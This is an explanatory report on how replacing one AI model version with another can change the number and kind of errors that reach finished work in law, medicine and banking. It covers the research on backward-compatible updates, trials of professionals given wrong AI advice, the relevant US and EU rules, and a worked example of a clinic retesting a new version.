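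Errors in court filings may be getting subtler. A US appeals court wrote in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). In Chicago, a brief for the city's housing authority misrepresented the law fourteen times. The court ordered one lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm to pay $49,500, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

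The typical penalty is much smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, and the median of those figures was $3,000. Some courts impose no penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which the majority of an appeals panel only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

Penalties are a poor measure of how serious a hallucination was, because judges also punish what lawyers do afterward. In *Fletcher*, the court said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Another appeals court made a similar point in June 2026 when it fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

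Fines also don't measure the harm to clients. Fortune (2026) describes an Alabama family whose lawyer cited nonexistent cases in a trust dispute. The state's supreme court dismissed the family's appeal.

### What a firm would have to log

A firm can calculate a rate per version only if it also logs the documents that turn out to be correct.

| What to log for every document | Why it matters |
|---|---|
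| Date, exact version, reasoning effort and web search setting | "ChatGPT" or "chat-latest" can mean many versions |
| Type of task and number of citations or claims | Staff may give a new version harder or longer work |
| Who checked it, and how thoroughly | An unchecked document is not an error-free one |
| Each error's type, severity and source | An error may come from the lawyer or the search tool |
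| When someone found the error, and the cost of fixing it | Errors that staff catch early cost less |

The firm would also need to check a random sample of documents in full, because complaints reveal only a fraction of the errors. Suppose it replaces one model version with another and gets these results.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Documents that led to an outside complaint | 6 (0.3%) | 12 (0.2%) |
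| Documents with an error in the random sample | 30 of 300 (10%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| Estimated documents with an error | 200 | 300 |

The sample suggests that the error rate halved, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02). Complaints doubled, however, so a partner who looked only at them might want the old version back. Complaints per document fell, but that could easily be luck. Only 3% to 4% of the faulty documents led to a complaint, so the firm would have needed years to settle the question from complaints alone.

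The comparison is fair only if both versions did similar work. During a changeover, the firm could assign documents to the two versions at random, or at least compare contracts with contracts and briefs with briefs. Checking both samples would take 300 hours at half an hour per document.

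## How people catch errors when a model's mistakes change

A new model version can make half as many errors as the old one and still leave more errors in a firm's finished work if the remaining errors are harder for reviewers to spot.

Suppose a firm's staff review the same amount of work from each version. They catch 95% of obvious errors, such as an invented court case, and 40% of subtle ones, such as a real case cited for something that isn't in it.

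| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 360 | 80 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 120 |
| All errors | 400 | 200 |
| Uncaught obvious errors (5%) | 18 | 4 |
| Uncaught subtle errors (60%) | 24 | 72 |
| All uncaught errors | 42 | 76 |

Uncaught errors rise by 81%, but the firm would probably think things had improved. Its reviewers catch 358 errors from the old version and 124 from the new one, so if the firm logged caught errors, it would see a 65% fall.

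The new version breaks even when it also leaves 42 errors uncaught. If s is the share of its 200 errors that are subtle, this happens when:

200 × [0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.60 × s] = 42

This gives s = 0.16 ÷ 0.55, or about 29%. The new version leaves fewer errors uncaught if no more than 58 of its 200 errors are subtle. The share of subtle errors was 10% in the old version, so it could almost triple before the benefit disappeared, but in the example it rises to 60%.

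The firm could also try to improve its reviewing, but to get back to 42 uncaught errors, staff would have to catch 68% of the subtle errors instead of 40%. Adding a second reviewer who misses errors independently of the first would cut the uncaught errors from 76 to about 43, which is no better than the old version with one reviewer.

### Catch rates in practice

The catch rates above are made up, but experiments suggest people miss many plausible errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to verify the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

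*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) compared silent defects with visible failures in programming tasks that 36 participants completed with an AI agent. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. In medicine, experts may not agree that a plausible statement is an error. Dinç and colleagues had four oncologists assess GPT-5 treatment plans, and no two flagged the same plan.

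Catch rates can also fall because errors become rarer. Suppose reviewers with the *EduPanel* experts' catch and false-alarm rates check 10,000 claims. If 400 are false, they catch 176 and wrongly query 960 true ones, about five false alarms per error caught. If 200 are false, they catch 88 and wrongly query 980, about 11 false alarms per error caught. Reviewers whose queries are so often wrong may start to query fewer claims.

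In visual searches, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an example of what psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who work under similar conditions can develop the same bias and so make correlated mistakes. A second reviewer would then help less than the calculation above suggests.

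If reviewers relax after an update, its benefit could shrink even if the mix of errors stayed the same. Suppose the new version made 180 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers would miss 21 of them at the original catch rates, but if their overall catch rate fell from 89.5% to 79%, they would miss 42, the same number as before the update.

### Updates that undo what users have learned

Reviewers usually learn where a system tends to go wrong and check those places most carefully. An update that changes where the errors occur can make this knowledge useless or even harmful.

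*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to the hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients. If the doctor double-checks only the predictions for younger patients, she will miss these errors, although she would have caught the old version's.

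Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game in which participants worked with an AI to decide whether objects were defective. For each object, they could accept the AI's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 of the 150 objects, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, after which Marvin might fail only on small blue squares, while others got an incompatible one, after which it made errors on objects it had previously got right.

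Players with the compatible update did better than they would have without any update. Players with the incompatible one did worse, even though Marvin had become more accurate, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

| A player who has learned all of Marvin's old errors | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|
| Before the update | 3.2 cents |
| After a compatible update, with the same habits | 3.2 cents |
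| After an update that moves every error to objects the player trusts | 0.2 cents |

The last row is a worst case, not a result from the experiment. The player still accepts 80% of the answers, but now 65% of all objects bring a gain and 15% bring a loss (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2).

The effect could be larger or smaller in professional work than in the game. Players could not judge an object for themselves, whereas a lawyer can read the case that a model cites. But players learned immediately whether they had been right. A lawyer may find out months later or never, so relearning a model's weaknesses could take much longer.

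People may not realize they need to relearn anything. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure an update by the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility score = items both versions got right ÷ items the old version got right

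In the hospital comparison that illustrated the paired test, the score would be 420 ÷ 440, or 95%.

Bansal and colleagues also retrained simple prediction models on more data and calculated their compatibility scores. One model for predicting hospital deaths became better at ranking patients by risk but scored only 40%. By their formula, if the old model was right on more than 62.5% of patients, a score that low means accuracy fell. But the 40% may measure something else, because they also write that the score is zero if all the new model's errors are new, which doesn't match the formula.

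A perfect score doesn't guarantee that an update is safe. In the example at the start of this section, the new version's 200 errors could all be on items the old version also got wrong. With no new errors, it would score 100%, but uncaught errors would still rise from 42 to 76 because many obvious errors had become subtle.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure in *MUSCLE* that would detect some of these changes. It counts every item on which the new version is wrong and its answer differs from the old version's, even if the old answer was also wrong. They argue that users may have learned to cope with the old mistakes. The measure doesn't show whether the new mistakes are harder to spot, which people would have to judge.

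### Training models to introduce fewer errors

Developers can train a new version to keep the old one's right answers. The simplest method, which Bansal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty for errors on examples the old model got right. In their tests on small models, the new model could keep more of those right answers with little loss of accuracy, but keeping nearly all of them made it less accurate.

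The method worked poorly on larger image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested essentially the same penalty at Amazon. When they trained a model twice on one set of images, the second model made new errors on 6.4% of them. The penalty reduced this only to 5.7%, and on another set it raised the share from 7.8% to 11.1%.

Yan and colleagues got better results with a method called focal distillation. They train the new model to match the scores the old model gives each possible label, especially on examples the old model got right. On the first set of images, this cut newly introduced errors from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate barely changed. Averaging several models cut new errors to 1.7%, but needed about 16 times as many parameters.

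Apple's MUSCLE method applies a similar idea to language models. Companies often adapt a general model to a task by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and they have to train a new one when the general model changes. MUSCLE trains this new adapter further, teaching it to imitate the ordinary new version where it predicts the next piece of text correctly and the old version where it doesn't.

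| Update and task | Accuracy, old → new | New errors, ordinary update | New errors with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → Llama 2, language understanding | 72.7% → 72.9% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2, language understanding | 69.8% → 78.0% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2, math | 30.0% → 48.2% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 → Phi 1.5, math | 3.4% → 30.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The ordinary Llama update raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but introduced errors on about one question in ten. MUSCLE cut these new errors by 41%, but it also raised the new version's accuracy to 79.5%, which reduces errors of every kind. Adjusting for this with a formula from Yan and colleagues leaves a reduction of about 21%, so roughly half of the improvement came from better overall accuracy. MUSCLE helped least when the new version was already much better than the old one, and in the last row it also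 lowered accuracy by three points.

Later researchers extended this work to other parts of a system. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies classifiers that gain new categories, which can crowd the old ones and make previously correct answers more likely to become wrong. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures errors that appear when a company replaces only the search component. A legal research tool could therefore start getting questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, even if its language model hadn't changed.

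How a company uses a model also affects how many regressions a model change causes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared two methods of asking models whether a document is relevant to a search. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash caused regressions in 4.8% of cases with one method and 11.5% with the other.

Two recent approaches avoid fully replacing the old answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds the ability to abstain without changing what the model would otherwise answer, and limits how many right answers the model may withhold. Sheng and Lu tested a system that sends questions back to the old version when the new one seems likely to have introduced an error. On multiple-choice questions, the best warning sign was the new version's confidence, but on harder math and coding it was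 more often how much the two versions' word probabilities differed.

A hospital that uses ChatGPT can't apply most of these methods itself, because they require training the model, reading its internal probabilities or keeping the old version available. They also treat all errors alike, so a developer could cut newly introduced errors without making the remaining ones easier to catch.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

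Several trials have measured what happens when professionals receive bad advice from AI. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six fictitious cases in 75 minutes. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. They reported the trial in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

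| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of each wrong recommendation. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. The score fell even though consulting ChatGPT was optional. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

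The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Part of the gap could be the benefit the other group got from correct recommendations. Half of the cases contained serious errors, far more than a doctor would expect from a good model. In ordinary use, errors would mislead doctors less often, but doctors might be less alert to them.

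In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training used ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

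The second trial suggests that warnings can help, but it does not show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light was responsible. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error. They may easily detect an error a researcher planted but miss one caused by a weakness all the models share. A green light could then make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

An experiment with radiologists more closely resembles what users experience when a model is updated, although it used simulated advice rather than a language model. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

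| Experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group followed many of the wrong ratings. A professional who has used a reliable version for months may trust it far more than participants did after ten correct ratings. However, the experiment had no group that saw errors from the start, so it doesn't show how much the early accuracy contributed to people following the wrong ratings.

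### Clinics where AI checked the clinicians

AI can also reduce errors by checking people's work. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert, but they decide how to respond. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect.

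*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool, which used GPT-4o, across 39,849 visits. Penda had assigned the clinicians at random. Independent physicians who didn't know about the tool reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The absolute effect was large because errors were common. The paper estimates that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that treatment errors occurred in roughly 48% of visits with the tool and 55% without it.

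OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it. The physicians judged errors from the notes alone, so clinicians could have appeared to make fewer errors partly because the tool prompted them to write better notes.

A later randomized trial makes that explanation more plausible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 Penda patients. Experts again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped patients a little, but the trial couldn't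 confirm it.

The main problem at Penda was too little reliance on the AI. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged only 42 to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified, and at least 521 of those must have involved ignoring an alert or following only part of it.

Penda's results don't contradict the trials that gave wrong advice, because clinicians at Penda made their own decision first. A mistaken alert could at worst lead them to change it. If the tool missed a problem, they were mostly no worse off than without it, unless the green signal made them careless. A doctor who starts from a model's diagnosis has to notice an error without an alert.

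### Which findings apply to a new version

Of these experiments with people, only the one by Bansal and colleagues changed the system after participants had learned to use it. It is direct evidence that a more accurate version can make a team perform worse, but it used a simple game, not a language model. The studies of newly introduced errors compare real language models but don't include the people who would have to catch those errors.

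The other trials tested AI assistance in general, not differences between model versions. Qazi and colleagues first varied whether the advice was right, then whether it came with warnings. Their two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, but the researchers planted the errors themselves, so comparing the results wouldn't show which version's errors are harder to catch. The trials do show that a model's errors can still do harm when reviewers are trained and free to ignore it.

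Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, so they can't show whether a newer model would help more. But they suggest that switching models carries a risk. Penda's staff spent months adjusting the prompt so that red alerts appeared only for serious problems, after finding that clinicians might ignore alerts if they saw too many. A new model could interpret the same prompt differently and trigger many more alerts, which might make it less useful to the clinic even if it were more accurate about each patient.

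To measure the effect of an update directly, researchers could let professionals use one version for several weeks, then switch half of them to a new one without changing the type of work. They would need to count the errors each group missed and separate the subtle ones from the obvious. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% would take about 200 errors from each version, or more if the same reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of error. If 2% of claims were false, researchers would have to check about 10,000 claims per version to find 200 errors. Planting errors would take less work, but the researchers would first have to find out what mix of errors each version makes.

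## What regulated professions must do when a model changes

A hospital or law firm that tests a model before using it has tested only one version, and the supplier decides how long that version stays available. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May 2026, OpenAI kept the old model available for three months, but only for paying ChatGPT users who selected it in their settings. OpenAI switched software that requested the model as chat-latest to the new version.

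A clinic that spent the full three months testing GPT-5.5 Instant would have finished at about the time OpenAI replaced it in August.

Few binding rules deal with this problem directly. This table covers the position in December 2026.

| Use | Measured error rate | Retest after a version change | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US software that counts as a medical device | Performance data, in most cases | Yes, for significant changes | Depends on the device |
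| US doctor using a general chatbot | No | No | Yes, under ordinary professional duties |
| US bank using generative AI | No general rule | No general rule | No general rule |
| US brokerage using generative AI | No | No specific rule | Reasonable supervision |
| US lawyer filing a brief | No | No | Yes |
| EU "high-risk" system | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for substantial changes, from the same dates | Yes, from the same dates |

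Regulators also publish guidance, which doesn't bind firms but often indicates what inspectors will ask about.

### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, it doesn't analyze medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that looks for strokes in brain scans is therefore a device, while a tool that lists treatment options alongside the relevant guidelines may not be. AI scribes that only draft notes generally aren't devices either, and a general-purpose chatbot doesn't become one just because a doctor asks it a medical question.

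The FDA does not require products outside the definition to be retested when the model changes. The main safeguard is the clinician's ordinary duty to check the output.

The maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA authorization for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some changes in advance, so the maker can release them without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

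Suppose the maker of the stroke software wants to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan could specify the test images and require the new version to find at least 92% of strokes without raising more false alarms than the old one. If the new version found only 90%, the maker could not release it under the plan.

The guidance is not binding, and makers don't have to submit a plan. But once the FDA authorizes a plan, the maker must follow it or seek a new authorization.

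These plans work best for changes the device maker controls. A company that builds a device on OpenAI's models can't describe what OpenAI will change next, but it can specify the tests the next version must pass. It would also need a fixed version of the model, because if it used chat-latest, patients could be exposed to a new version before the company had tested it.

### Banks and brokerages

For 15 years, the main US guidance on bank models was a regulators' letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

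A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For example, the guidance covers a bank's statistical model for predicting loan defaults, but not a chatbot that summarizes loan applications. The regulators still expect the bank to determine suitable controls for the chatbot through its own risk management.

The guidance wouldn't require a fixed retest even if it covered chatbots. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, and the timing of later checks depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance sets no maximum error rate. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

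In April the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI. By June, without waiting for that information, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk levels for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

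In November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Following an executive order, the framework calls AI "super intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no requirements for banks, but suggests that they may reassess each use of AI after a material change and adapt their testing to models that suppliers update continuously.

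The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. The OCC (2026) says a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same reasoning, a new version of the drafting model would need less testing than a small change to the payment program.

A bank also has to decide which updates are material. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 is presumably material. An update to the model behind chat-latest could change the answers just as much, but a bank that doesn't monitor the model may not notice that it needs reassessing.

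US brokerages have a binding rule on supervision but none specific to model versions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) confirms that this rule applies to generative AI. If a firm uses AI for the supervision itself, the report says its procedures "may consider" the model's accuracy, but this is only a suggestion.

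FINRA describes more specific practices. According to Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI* (2026), they include testing a model's reliability and accuracy, logging prompts and outputs, tracking the model version and having people validate the results. A brokerage that followed them could trace a false figure in a client letter to a particular version, which the records of court cases rarely allow. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms consider testing again as models evolve, but this is a law firm's advice, not a rule.

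In its next report, published on December 7, 2026, FINRA focuses more on agents. A quarter of its member firms report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA warns that agents can compound hallucinated errors. An agent that misreads a client's income, for example, may then calculate the wrong risk level and recommend an unsuitable fund. FINRA suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down.

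### Lawyers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is the best-known US guidance on lawyers' use of generative AI. It is advisory, but it interprets professional duties, such as competence, that states have adopted in binding rules. Lawyers have to verify a model's output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, but the opinion doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

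It does allow lawyers to check less in some circumstances, such as when their experience with a tool gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it. Similarly, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large number of contracts may not need to read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

Both reasons for checking less become weaker when the model changes. A lawyer who compared 40 of GPT-5.3 Instant's summaries with the original contracts doesn't know whether GPT-5.5 Instant would leave out the same clauses. The opinion doesn't explicitly require a new test after each update, but under it lawyers should keep up with changes in their tools. A lawyer who relies on an earlier test should therefore repeat it on the new version or go back to reading every contract.

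For court filings, the duty is stricter and doesn't depend on the model. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Some courts have added rules about AI. Since December 2023, the federal trial court for eastern Texas has required lawyers to review and verify any computer-generated content. Some individual judges require a certificate stating whether a lawyer used AI and checked the result. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar certificate but dropped the idea in 2024.

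None of these rules requires the lawyer to test a model, because they apply to the finished document. The lawyer's duty stays the same when the model changes, but it can become harder to carry out if more of the errors are real cases cited for the wrong point. Judges sanction lawyers for false citations in a brief, however well the model performed on a benchmark.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use. The Act sets no maximum error rate, and makers can use a measure other than hallucination rate.

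These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them just before the first were due to start in August 2026. It took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, starting December 2, 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, starting August 2, 2028. The delay gives the EU time to publish technical standards on how to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Organizations must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use.

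Many professional uses will remain outside the high-risk category. For example, the category includes systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not a law firm's own research tool.

A "substantial modification" to a system in the category will require a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. A change is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Suppose a company sells banks a credit-assessment tool that runs on a language model. If the original assessment covered future model versions and the tests they must pass, replacing the model might not count as substantial. Without such a plan, the replacement would probably count as substantial if the new version were less accurate. A bank that replaced the model itself could take on the maker's legal duties.

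The rule could also discourage some updates, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier might retain an outdated model to keep the exemption, even if a newer one hallucinated less.

### A retest, step by step

Most of these rules leave the method to the firm, so a firm that wants to compare two versions has to design its own test. For example, a clinic that uses a model to draft hospital discharge summaries might need such a test when the supplier announces a new version.

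The clinic should start by pinning both versions, which means using fixed copies of the models where the supplier offers them. It should also use the same settings and system prompt for both. If the new version needs a different prompt to work well, the clinic is comparing two whole systems and should record that. It should save several of the old version's answers to every test prompt, because it can't generate more once the supplier retires that version.

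The test prompts should be a random sample of the clinic's own past cases, with patients' identities removed. The clinic should keep them private and make sure the supplier can't use them for training. It also needs a separate set of cases for adjusting the prompt. Otherwise, staff could keep changing the prompt until the new version did well on the test, and learn little about how it would perform on other patients. A few test cases should have something missing, such as a medication list that failed to attach, to see whether the model flags the gap or invents drugs to fill it.

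Next, clinicians mark the summaries without knowing which version produced each one. They count omissions as well as false statements and grade each error by severity. A wrong appointment time might be minor, a missing follow-up test serious and a missing penicillin allergy critical. This invented example has 400 cases, and each summary counts once, under its worst error. An error counts as newly introduced only if the old version's summary of the same case had no errors.

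| Worst error | Old version | New version | Newly introduced | Limit on newly introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 40 | 22 | 8 | 20 |
| Serious | 13 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Any | 56 | 32 | 13 | |

The new version made errors in 43% fewer summaries, and a paired statistical test would show that this is unlikely to be luck. It still fails, because it introduced two critical errors and the clinic's limit was zero. The clinic should write down its limits before anyone sees the results, since the overall improvement would make it tempting to raise this one. It should also look for errors that became more severe. If the old version got a patient's appointment time wrong and the new one leaves out the same patient's allergy, the error doesn't count as newly introduced because the summary already had one, but the patient is in more danger.

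If the new version goes over the limit, the clinic should investigate. It could rerun the two failed cases several times on both versions to see whether the errors recur. It might find that the new version misses allergies recorded only in scanned letters. The clinic could then keep the old version for patients with scanned letters, or add an automatic allergy check and test the result on fresh cases.

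A limit of zero critical errors is a crude criterion in a test of 400 summaries. A new version that makes a critical error in only one summary in 400, on average, would fail 63% of the time (1 − 0.9975⁴⁰⁰). A version that passes could still have a true rate as high as about 0.75%. For rare but dangerous errors, the clinic needs extra cases chosen for their risk, such as patients with severe allergies. It should report those results separately, because they don't represent its usual mix of patients.

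If the new version passes, the clinic can begin by using it for a tenth of its discharge summaries, assigned at random, and have clinicians check a sample in full. Testing the results too often can cause false alarms. If the clinic ran a separate statistical test each week for ten weeks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). It could instead set a stricter weekly threshold or fix a few dates for formal decisions, while still investigating any critical error at once. As Morrison Foerster explains, the OCC framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

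The clinic should also rerun a small set of prompts every week, even when the supplier hasn't announced a change. If the answers suddenly become much shorter or start omitting a section, the supplier may have changed the model without changing its name.

Sometimes the supplier will retire the old version before the retest is finished. The Federal Reserve guidance covers a similar case, where a bank urgently needs a model it hasn't finished validating. It recommends considering the model's limitations more carefully, informing the people affected, and limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The clinic could likewise use the new version only for simple cases and have a second clinician read each summary. It could also return to writing the summaries by hand.

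### Cost and short model lifetimes

The most obvious objection is cost. If two clinicians each spend six minutes on every summary, marking both versions' summaries of 400 cases takes 160 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $24,000 per update, or $96,000 a year if the model changes every three months.

The clinic can reduce this by reusing the marks for the version it has already adopted and marking only the next version, which takes 80 hours. But the clinicians would then know that every summary came from the new version. Mixing in 50 old summaries would add ten hours and help keep the marking blind. It would also show whether the clinicians had become stricter or more lenient since the last test, as the experts in the German study of mouth cancer may have done.

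Clinics could also share the work, with ten of them each marking 40 cases. A shared set is more likely to leak, though, and may not match each clinic's patients or prompts, so each clinic would still need a smaller test of its own.

A second objection is that testing delays improvements. In the example, serious or critical errors fell from 16 summaries in 400 to 10. If the clinic writes 1,000 summaries a week, each week of delay leaves staff about 15 more drafts with such an error to catch, or 90 over a six-week retest. This is a real drawback, but the clinic can't know beforehand that the new version is better. If the rates were reversed, switching immediately would add 15 faulty drafts a week. The clinic would limit the harm in either case by using the new version for a tenth of the summaries as soon as it passes a short check for critical errors.

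Short model lifetimes make the problem worse. If a version lasts 13 weeks and the retest takes six, the clinic can use each tested version for only seven weeks. Preparing the cases and booking the clinicians in advance could cut the test to two weeks. If a supplier offers fixed copies that last longer, the clinic could also skip some releases, though it would miss their improvements. Large customers may be able to negotiate a minimum notice period before the supplier withdraws a version. A clinic that relies on ChatGPT's default model has little control over the schedule, which is a good reason not to use it for discharge summaries.

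A retest is still necessary when a professional checks every document, because people often miss plausible errors, and an update can move errors to places they have learned to trust. The retest can show them where the new weak points are. In the clinic's case, staff would know to check scanned letters for allergies.

A full retest isn't worthwhile for every use. A firm that uses a model only to suggest titles for internal memos could reasonably try 20 prompts on the new version and read the answers.
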